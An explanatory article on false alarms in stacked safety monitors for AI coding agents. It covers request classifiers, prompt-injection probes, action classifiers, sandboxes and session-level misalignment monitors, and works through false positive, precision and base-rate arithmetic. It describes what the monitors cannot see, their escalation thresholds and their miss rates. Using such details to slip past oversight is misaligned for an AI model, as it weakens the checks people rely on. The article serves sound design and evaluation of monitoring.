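# False alarms in layered safety monitoring of AI agents

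## What monitors watch an AI agent, and what counts as a false alarm?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Each step is an action, and a continuous period of work is a session. Agents can delete files, send data to outsiders and change live systems, so the companies that build them use monitors to check for danger. A monitor is any check of an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, whether by software, another model or a person. Several monitors usually apply to the same agent at once, and together they form a stack. Every monitor sometimes flags something harmless, which engineers call a false positive, or false alarm. False alarms cause delays or worse answers.

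### A bug fix and the checks around it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, run the tests and push the change (upload it to the team's shared code repository). The agents that appear most often below are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The first monitor checks the user's request. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older and less capable model answers instead. Most requests to fix bugs don't trigger this switch, but a request to fix a login page might if the developer asks how an attacker would exploit the bug. Users can turn off the automatic switch. According to Anthropic, a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

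The model may also refuse on its own because of its training. The developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, although the API returns both as a "refusal". Anyone counting false alarms needs to make the same distinction, because retuning a classifier won't change the model's own refusals. Researchers call both cases over-refusal when the request was harmless.

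Next the agent reads source files, error logs, and perhaps a web page about the error message. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, text that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a probe that scans such material before the agent receives it. The probe leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that the agent should stick to what the user asked for.

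When the agent acts, a setting determines how its actions are checked. In Manual mode, Claude Code requires the developer's approval for most edits and commands. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model called the action classifier takes over most of these approvals. Under Anthropic's fixed order, the developer's rules generally apply first. Read-only actions and edits inside the working directory then mostly pass automatically, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. The edit that fixes the bug therefore triggers no review, but the test command does unless the developer has written a narrow rule that allows it.

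The classifier also checks the push. By default it allows the push unless, for example, it would overwrite the repository's history or leak secrets. In March 2026 the default rules blocked a push straight to the main branch, but by November they allowed it, so the same harmless push could raise an alarm in spring and none in autumn.

In the March 2026 design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results so that text planted in them cannot reach the classifier. As a result, the classifier lacks some relevant context. For example, if the agent looked up a job's number before cancelling the job, the classifier cannot distinguish a correct number from an invented one.

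Codex has a different first barrier, a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace and keeps it off the network. The agent must ask for approval to cross that boundary. OpenAI explains that a developer can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewing agent can answer in the developer's place.

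The last monitor reviews the whole session. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that runs alongside the agent and reviews the model's reasoning and actions across a conversation, without holding up each step. It can send an alert and, in some set-ups, stop the conversation. By then the push may already have gone through, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI uses a similar check on its own coding agents, in which a model reads finished sessions and sends suspicious cases to people.

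These monitors respond in different ways when they fire, and the cost of a false alarm follows the response. A mistaken warning costs very little. A mistaken block on an action usually costs one retry, because Claude Code passes the reason back to the agent and lets it look for another route. Sending a request to a weaker model lasts longer, since later turns of the conversation stay with that model. A stopped conversation is worse still: OpenAI offers no general way to resume one. Escalation, passing the decision to a person, spends human attention. In Claude Code it happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, when auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. (A run without a person at the keyboard has nobody to ask. The blocked action simply does not run, and the agent carries on.)

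### Counting the errors

Many automated monitors score each item by how dangerous it looks and fire when the score reaches a threshold. The table below gives invented counts for one monitor at two thresholds. At both thresholds, it examines the same 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless.

| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged (true positive) | 90 | 70 |
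| Dangerous and let through (false negative, or miss) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positive) | 495 | 99 |
| Harmless and let through (true negative) | 9,405 | 9,801 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are dangerous before any monitor looks at them. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, at either threshold. The other rates depend on the setting. At the low threshold:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 495 / 9,900 = 5%.
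- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous items that it lets through: 10 / 100 = 10%.
- Recall is one minus the miss rate, so 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous: 90 / (90 + 495), or about 15%.

The first and last of these are easy to confuse. In this example, the false positive rate is 5%, but about 85% of the alarms are false because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones.

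Raising the threshold cuts the false positive rate to 1% and increases precision to about 41%, but it also triples the misses. It removes 396 false alarms and lets 20 more dangerous actions through, or about one extra miss for every 20 false alarms avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss could do. It probably is for an agent that can only edit a scratch copy of the code, but may well not be for one with access to a production database.

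A monitor without a numerical score can face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's action classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking, much like a low threshold. The second reasons about the actions the first flags. On its own, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the miss rates from a separate set of only 52 dangerous actions. The classifier's precision can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the base rate of dangerous actions.

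A false positive rate is almost meaningless on its own, because any monitor can reach zero by never firing. The US standards institute, NIST (2003), wrote that testers of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch networks for attacks, must use the same configuration to measure false positives and hits. Otherwise, a vendor could report the low false positive rate of a lenient setting beside the high hit rate of a strict one.

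A better monitor can partly escape the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company first blocked almost all biology questions, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Fallbacks to the weaker model on biology fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not report a miss rate alongside the 85%, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from the classifier separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately and how much came from it being more lenient.

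### Three meanings of "false positive"

Calculating any of these rates requires sorting the flagged items into harmless and dangerous, but people use "false positive" to mean quite different things.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. One lead analyst said that 99% of the alarms were false positives. The interviews showed that most of these were not errors but benign triggers, alerts that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate explanation. For instance, one rule kept correctly reporting outdated, vulnerable versions of Java that customers already knew about and had decided to keep.

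Official definitions do not settle how to count such a case. NIST's glossary entry for *False Positive* lists several. The Java alert is not a false positive if the term means an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability, but it arguably is one if the term means harmless activity that a tool classifies as malicious.

Even with a clear definition, it can be hard to tell a benign trigger from an error. A customer of one centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so each sale set off an alarm for a database attack. If the rule is meant to find those two words, it worked and the sale was a benign trigger, but if it is meant to find attacks, it made an error. The second reading seems more useful, because the alarm was for an attack and there was none.

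Some alerts are accurate but require no action. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre and separated successful attacks from failed ones. At least 27% of the alerts were for failed attempts, and a further 49% were benign triggers. A monitor is right to report a failed attack because the hostile activity is real, but there may be no damage to repair.

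Hospitals make much the same distinction for bedside alarms. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) separates technically false alarms from those that are technically correct but clinically irrelevant. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) gives a brief dip in blood oxygen as an example of a clinically irrelevant alarm. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), the international standard for medical alarms defines an alarm as actionable if it calls for an intervention within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration.

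All three can occur during the bug fix. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary test run for an attempt to send data outside, it has made an error. The agent might also amend a commit (a saved set of changes) that the developer made that morning. This matches a rule, because Claude Code's default rules block changes to commits from before the session. If the developer has no objection to the change, the match is a benign trigger. And if the probe finds a real prompt injection on a web page, but the agent would have ignored the injection anyway, the alert is true and needs no action.

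Each kind of alarm calls for a different remedy. An error calls for a better detector. A benign trigger usually calls for giving the monitor more context. Anthropic, for example, advises that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. A true alert that needs no action can stay on record without interrupting anyone. Some products therefore make people classify alerts. Microsoft requires anyone closing an incident in its security product Sentinel to label it, with separate options for "suspicious but expected", for faulty alert logic and for faulty data. But a measure of how much work a monitor disrupts should count all three kinds, because the developer waits just as long for each.

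AI companies further complicate the definition of a false alarm by blocking some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's biology classifier has a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that it blocks out of caution. In August 2026, Anthropic counted these blocks as false positives. A month later, writing about Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this definition excludes the margin, so a company could lower its false positive rate by widening what it intends to block.

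### Per request, per action, per session, per user

A reported rate should also state what it counts and out of what total. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. The denials were about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer route, so the user had to step in for only three actions, or 0.03% of the total. None of these percentages is a false positive rate, because some or all of the denials may have been correct.

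Alarm rates are higher per session than per action, since one session can hold hundreds of actions and a single alarm marks the whole session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Anthropic's earlier test, the same product's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The two figures are compatible because Gusto's is per session and includes correct denials. Fable 5's request classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions at launch, a figure that also includes justified triggers.

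A false alarm on one request can also affect the answers that follow. After Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation. In a conversation of 30 turns, a single false alarm at the fifth turn flags 3% of the requests, but the weaker model gives 26 of the 30 answers. Bricken and colleagues note that when several agents share a session, only the agent that received the refusal switches models, so counting the whole session as degraded would overstate the loss.

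Companies' figures most often leave out the share of users affected. A trigger in 5% of sessions could mean that every user sees an alarm in one of every twenty sessions, or that one user in twenty sees an alarm in every session. Fable 5's launch was probably closer to the second case. The classifier blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist could run into it daily while most programmers never saw it.

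## How fast do false alarms grow as monitors and steps are added?

A published false positive rate usually describes one monitor judging one item. A developer works with all the monitors running for a whole session, so they care about the chance that at least one monitor stops something harmless before the task is done. That chance rises with each added monitor or step, at a rate that depends largely on whether the monitors make the same mistakes.

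### Several monitors, one action

Take a stack in which any monitor can stop the work. A harmless action gets through only if every monitor allows it. A monitor with false positive rate f allows a harmless action with probability 1 − f. If the monitors err independently, so that a false alarm from one tells us nothing about the others, these probabilities multiply. For k monitors, the false alarm rate of the stack is

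F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)

Five monitors that each flag 2% of harmless actions together allow 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of them, so F is 9.6%. Adding the five rates gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts an action twice if two monitors flag it. Adding is a good approximation only when the rates are small. Five monitors at 20% flag 67% of harmless actions, but adding their rates gives 100%.

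The same formula applies when people take one test repeatedly, and cancer screening offers a way to check it. According to *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, a common stool test for bowel cancer has a false positive rate of about 2% at a standard cut-off. By the formula, about 96 in every 1,000 healthy people should get at least one false alarm over five rounds. Researchers estimated 91 to 98 per 1,000 over five rounds of a programme in north-eastern Italy that used this cut-off.

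### Many actions in a row

If each action has a false alarm rate of F, the chance of at least one false alarm in n actions is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, again assuming independence. The table applies this formula to the two rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's action classifier (0.4% for the full classifier and 8.5% for its first stage alone) and to 2% for comparison.

| Harmless actions checked | 0.4% per action | 2% per action | 8.5% per action |
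|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 18% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 0.4%, a developer has an even chance of seeing a false alarm after about 173 actions. At 8.5% it takes eight.

Only the actions that a monitor checks count toward n, and many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. If 0.4% is the rate for reviewed actions and the classifier reviews 20 actions out of 100, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is 8%, compared with 33% if it reviewed all 100.

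The harm from false alarms also depends on what each alarm triggers. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false alarm ended the session instead of causing one retry. Three blocks in a row bring in a person. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would cause this about once in 160,000 sessions of 100 actions. It probably happens much more often, because a retry often resembles the action that the classifier has just blocked, and whatever misled the classifier is still there.

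In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find errors in worked physics solutions. In one version of the test, the model judged a single step at a time, and one flag at any step marked the whole solution as faulty. DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the solutions that contained no error, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. If every solution had ten steps, the formula would give per-step false alarm rates of roughly 16% and 0.3%. However, some of the false alarms may have occurred because a model judging step by step cannot see where the argument is going, rather than because there were many steps.

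### When monitors flag the same things

Real monitors are rarely independent. Without that assumption, the individual rates only fix a range:

largest fᵢ ≤ F ≤ sum of all fᵢ (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

F is lowest when the most sensitive monitor flags every harmless action that the others flag, and highest when no two monitors flag the same harmless action. For five monitors that each have a 2% false alarm rate, F lies between 2% and 10%. The simple formula, which assumes the monitors are independent, gives 9.6%, so for small rates it is nearly a worst case.

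For two monitors, a correlation fills in the range. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two safeguards miss the same attack, and the same algebra works for false alarms. Both monitors flag a harmless action with probability

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

If two monitors have false alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the chance F that at least one raises a false alarm is f₁ + f₂ minus the chance that both do. The chance that both do rises with ρ, the correlation between their false alarms. Two monitors with false alarm rates of 2% each have a combined rate of 3.96% if ρ is 0, about 3% if ρ is 0.5, and 2% if ρ is 1.

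False alarms from different guardrails probably overlap to some extent, because guardrails that learn from similar examples of attacks can pick up the same shortcuts, such as treating certain words as a sign of danger. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guardrails on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. As the number of such words rose from one to three, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite, from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and from zero to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. The counts are small, with at most a dozen prompts flagged, and two other guardrails flagged none, so the shortcut is avoidable.

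Monitors may also run on related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and higher still between accurate models. This result does not transfer directly to monitors, because a monitor that can only answer "harmless" or "dangerous" has one way to be wrong about an item, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. F depends on whether they go wrong on the same items.

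The evidence is mixed on how much different models' errors overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same question correlated at about 0.65 when extreme cases were given less weight, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. This suggests that a second monitor from another vendor may not make independent errors. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found much less overlap when five models searched computer records for signs of an attack. Of their distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models and 19 from four or more. This task is much closer to what a monitor does, so I would not assume a high overlap for any particular stack of monitors without measuring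 it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the combined false alarm rate of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They sent it 100 harmless prompts with one safeguard active at a time, and between 8% and 39% went unanswered, depending on the safeguard. The combined rate could therefore have been anywhere from 39% to 100%, and would have been 81% if the false alarms were independent. Across the separate tests, 60% of the prompts were stopped by at least one safeguard, so the false alarms overlapped more than independent ones would.

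Some of this overlap came from the model. Vicuna refused 8% of the prompts even without any safeguard, and those refusals were counted as false alarms for each safeguard. If the same eight prompts were refused every time and the remaining false alarms were independent, the expected total would be about 68%. More than half of the gap between 81% and 60% would then come from Vicuna's own refusals rather than from similarities between the safeguards.

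With all seven safeguards running at once, 83% of the prompts went unanswered. The complete stack stopped 23 prompts that no safeguard had stopped alone. One of the seven adds instructions to the model's context, and another replaces the prompt with altered copies and takes a majority vote. Both change what the model does and what the remaining safeguards check. Separate measurements aren't enough to calculate F for a stack with parts like these, so the only reliable way to find it is to run the whole stack on harmless work.

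### When false alarms gather in a few sessions

Independence can fail across sessions as well as across monitors. Suppose that a tenth of sessions have a false alarm rate of 4% per action and the rest have none. The average is still 0.4% per action. If each session has 100 actions, an affected session has a 98.3% chance of at least one false alarm, so 9.8% of all sessions would have one. If every session had the average rate, 33% of sessions would have at least one.

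| | Every session at 0.4% | A tenth at 4%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 actions, on average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sessions with at least one | 33% | 9.8% |
| Average number in an affected session | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Both cases produce the same number of alarms, and therefore the same amount of work for reviewers. But in the clustered case, a few developers get about four alarms in every session, while most never notice the monitor.

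False alarms are likely to cluster whenever some harmless work looks more dangerous than other harmless work. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors to block about 1% of a collection of harmless general instructions. At the same setting, it blocked 26% of another collection, made up of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. A user whose daily work resembled the second collection would face far more false alarms than a 1% rate would produce. Medicine has the same pattern. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* estimated the chance of at least one false positive over ten mammography visits at 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for women without one.

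Successive checks within a session can overlap too, especially if a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every action. At action 51, it judges much the same text that it passed at action 50. The same overlap occurs in experiments when researchers test their data repeatedly as it comes in. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 100 such tests, each at a 5% false positive threshold. At least one test gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with the 99.4% expected if the tests had been independent.

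For a given average false-alarm rate, the simple formula tends to overstate the share of sessions with at least one false alarm. It still gives the right average number of false alarms, because averages add whether or not the errors are related.

### What the extra alarms buy

Stacking also catches more. A dangerous action gets through only if every monitor misses it, so with independent monitors the miss rates multiply. The monitor in the previous section's example had a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10% at its low threshold. Here is what happens when independent copies of it form a stack:

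| Monitors | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |

Each new monitor adds almost the same number of false alarms, but there are fewer and fewer misses left for it to prevent. The second monitor catches another 9% of dangerous actions. The third catches another 0.9%, for nearly the same increase in false alarms. (A design that blocks only when a second monitor agrees has the opposite effect on both columns.)

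Adding a second monitor helps less when both monitors tend to miss the same actions. If the misses of the first two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of dangerous actions, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none of the pairs let fewer attacks through than its stronger member did alone. Adding the weaker member would have increased false alarms without measurably reducing the number of attacks that got through.

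The best monitor to add to an existing one raises false alarms on the same cases but has different misses. Two monitors may well overlap in one type of error and not the other, so a designer needs to know the correlation for each. Anthropic gives a plausible reason to expect different misses from two of the layers in Claude Code. A prompt injection has to get past both the probe and the action classifier, and the classifier never sees the injected text. Anthropic describes the two layers as compounding but does not give a combined miss rate.

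### Do five guardrails at 90% accuracy leave 59%?

A popular version of the stacking argument starts from each guardrail's accuracy. The tianpan.co blog post *LLM Guardrails in Production* puts overall correctness at 59% for five guardrails that are each 90% accurate, and at under 35% for ten. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* converts the 59% into a 41% block rate for legitimate traffic. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* gives a similar figure, with a false positive 40% of the time.

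0.9⁵ is indeed 0.59, but the calculation assumes that the guardrails err independently and that any single mistake makes the whole stack wrong. The second assumption is false for misses, because another guardrail can still catch an attack that one misses. Suppose five guardrails each independently flag 10% of harmless items and miss 10% of dangerous ones. Together they allow 59% of the harmless items and stop 99.999% of the dangerous ones. If half of all items were dangerous, the stack would be right about 80% of the time.

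Splunk's version also treats accuracy as if it were one minus the false positive rate, but accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across both harmless and dangerous items. On a test set that is half dangerous, a guardrail can reach 90% accuracy with no false alarms and a 20% miss rate, or with no misses and a 20% false positive rate. Five guardrails of the first kind would block no legitimate traffic, while five of the second kind would block 67% of it.

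Real guardrails can differ in their false alarm rates even when their overall scores are similar. *Exstill* (2026) compared its own guardrail with Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were within one point of each other, but Exstill's guardrail flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many.

Estimating the false positive rate from accuracy works much better in live traffic. If only 1% of items are dangerous, a guardrail with 90% accuracy must have a false positive rate between 9.1% and 10.1%, because nearly all items are harmless. Splunk's 41% is then about right for independent guardrails. But 90% accuracy would be very poor in that setting, since a guardrail that never fired would reach 99%. Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of dangerous items than live traffic does, so a benchmark accuracy of 90% is little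 help in predicting how much legitimate work a stack will block.

### Working backwards from a budget

The formula also runs in reverse. Suppose a company decides that at most 5% of harmless sessions may contain a false alarm, and that five monitors each check all 100 actions. That makes 500 checks. Each can have a false positive rate of

f = 1 − 0.95^(1/500) ≈ 0.01%

or about one false alarm in 9,700 checks. The full classifier in Claude Code, at 0.4%, is about 40 times over this limit. Dividing 5% by 500 also gives 0.01%, and this simpler sum is safe whatever the overlap, because F can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. Overlap only leaves room to spare. If all five monitors always flagged the same actions, each could have a rate of about 0.05%.

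The monitors need not share the false alarm budget equally. In the bug fix from the previous section, the request check and the session review might each give only one verdict per session. A company could then allow 1% for each and keep 3% for an action classifier, or 0.03% for each of 100 actions. Sending the classifier fewer harmless actions would allow a higher rate per action.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is no higher than 0.01% per check, a tester would need about 30,000 independent harmless checks with no false alarms. Testing whole sessions takes far less data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for monitors that predict whether an agent's run will end in a wrong answer. It records the most alarming score that each run in a sample of successful runs reached at any step, then sets the threshold so that, with high confidence,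 no more than a chosen share of such runs would ever cross it. The steps don't have to be independent or fixed in number. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful runs.

They also tested a simple cut-off at each step on one set of questions, aiming to stop no more than 40% of successful runs. The cut-off stopped a run whenever the monitor's estimated chance of success fell below 40%. It stopped 60% of successful runs, because every step gave the score another opportunity to fall below the cut-off. Their full method, which also combines the scores from successive steps into one measure of evidence, stopped 31% of successful runs. It caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 84% for the simple cut-off.

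A session budget can still hide clustering. If all the false alarms fall within one tenth of sessions, a company can meet its 5% limit even though half the sessions in that tenth have a false alarm. The threshold also keeps false alarms within the limit only for work like the sample used to set it. *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm for agents that operate a computer, reports that the false alarm rate tripled when a calibrated threshold was moved to a new setting.

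## Why can most alerts be false when every monitor is accurate?

A monitor can flag very little harmless work and still raise alerts that are nearly all false. The false positive rate, the share of harmless work that gets flagged, matters most to the developer whose work is stopped. A reviewer who opens an alert cares about precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends on how many dangerous actions there are. In a week with no dangerous actions, every alert is false, however good the monitor is.

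### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to programs that watch computers for break-ins. It began with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

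The same count works for any monitor. Let π be the base rate, R the recall and f the false positive rate. A share πR of all items is dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of an alert given danger into the chance of danger given an alert.

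Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. With two intrusions, about 20 of the million records are hostile, so π is about 2 in 100,000.

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 66% |
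| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, alongside two real ones, if the day's records form 100,000 events of ten records each, as Axelsson assumed.

Axelsson concluded that false positives limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared the required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while three came close.

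The conclusion depends on how people respond to false alarms as well as on arithmetic. Axelsson believed that an officer would soon ignore a detector if half its alarms were false, even with enough time to check them all. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

### An agent taking 100,000 actions a day

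The same formula applies to AI agents, but it requires an assumed base rate. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that it has the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's full action classifier, 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate. The monitor then flags about eight of the ten harmful actions. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 400 false alerts, so its precision is about 2%.

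A different base rate gives a very different answer:

| Share of actions that are harmful | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.83 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.02% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. Half the alerts would be true if about 1 in 200 actions were harmful.

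Even at 2% precision, an alert is informative. Before the alert, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The alert multiplies those odds by R/f, which is 0.83/0.004 or about 208, raising them to 1 to 48. A reviewer can look at 408 actions instead of 100,000 and still find eight of the ten harmful ones.

About 99.998% of the actions that pass without an alert are harmless, but 99.99% of all actions were harmless to begin with. Axelsson pointed out that the first figure stays near 100% whatever the monitor's recall, so it is a poor way to judge a monitor.

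If reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 408 daily alerts, the reviews take 34 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than four people. The reviewers spend about four hours for each harmful action they find. If harmful actions are ten times rarer, the daily workload stays almost the same, but finding each one takes about 40 hours.

### Why better recall barely helps

Perfect recall would raise precision in this example only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Recall is already 83%, so it can grow by about a fifth at most, while the false positive rate can fall by a much larger factor. Halving that rate to 0.2% would raise precision to 4%, and cutting it to 0.04% would raise precision to 17%. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 12,000.

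The classifier's fast first stage has higher recall than the full classifier, but its false positive rate is 8.5%, so its precision would be only 0.1% if it were used alone at the same base rate.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the same pattern for one monitor, AlignmentCheck, run on two models. The test used recorded agent runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, some of which had been hijacked by planted instructions. With a Llama model, the monitor flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% and 4%. If attackers had hijacked 2% of runs, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude, even though Claude had slightly lower recall. On a second benchmark, Claude had higher recall but lower precision, because it flagged more of the harmless runs than Llama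 did.

Recall still matters for safety. In the agent example, perfect recall would catch nearly two more harmful actions every day, but it would barely raise precision because of the 400 false alerts.

### What counts as one item?

Axelsson's 66% precision depends on what he counted. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per ten-record event, his site has about one false alarm and two real ones a day. If the same rate applied to each record, the day's million records would produce ten false alarms. Precision by record would still be about 66%, since the detector would flag 20 hostile records and ten harmless ones. But the 20 hostile records come from only two intrusions, so the officer would have two real cases and up to ten false ones to investigate, and precision by case could be as low as 17%. Axelsson acknowledged that fixing the unit at ten records largely sidestepped this question.

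For agents, the choice is often between actions and sessions. Suppose the 100,000 actions come from 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and a reviewer opens each flagged session once. Precision per action is about 2% in all three of these cases, but precision per session varies:

| How alarms and harm are spread | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions flagged | Precision per session |
|---|---|---|---|
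| False alarms independent, harm in ten sessions | 327 | 9 | 2.6% |
| False alarms all in a tenth of sessions, harm in ten sessions | 97 | 8 or 9 | 8% |
| False alarms independent, harm all in one session | 330 | 1 | 0.3% |

A reviewer has less work when false alarms cluster in the same sessions, because one look at a session can dismiss several of them. If harmful actions cluster in a few sessions, a smaller share of the flagged sessions are harmful, although the monitor is then almost certain to flag each harmful session at least once.

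*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found some clustering of flags when testing a detector for tool calls that leak information. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call, about 69% of episodes (the test's equivalent of sessions) would have had at least one flag if flags were independent, but only 59% did. The formula for precision per call still holds, since it depends only on the average rates.

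### The missing base rate

Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective, and the figures for agents are no more certain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical actions, uses a base rate of 8%, which is roughly the share of users' queries that are malicious. Its researchers chose this as the closest available substitute for the rate at which models misbehave, and acknowledged that the two are different. The monitor in the agent example would have a precision of 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

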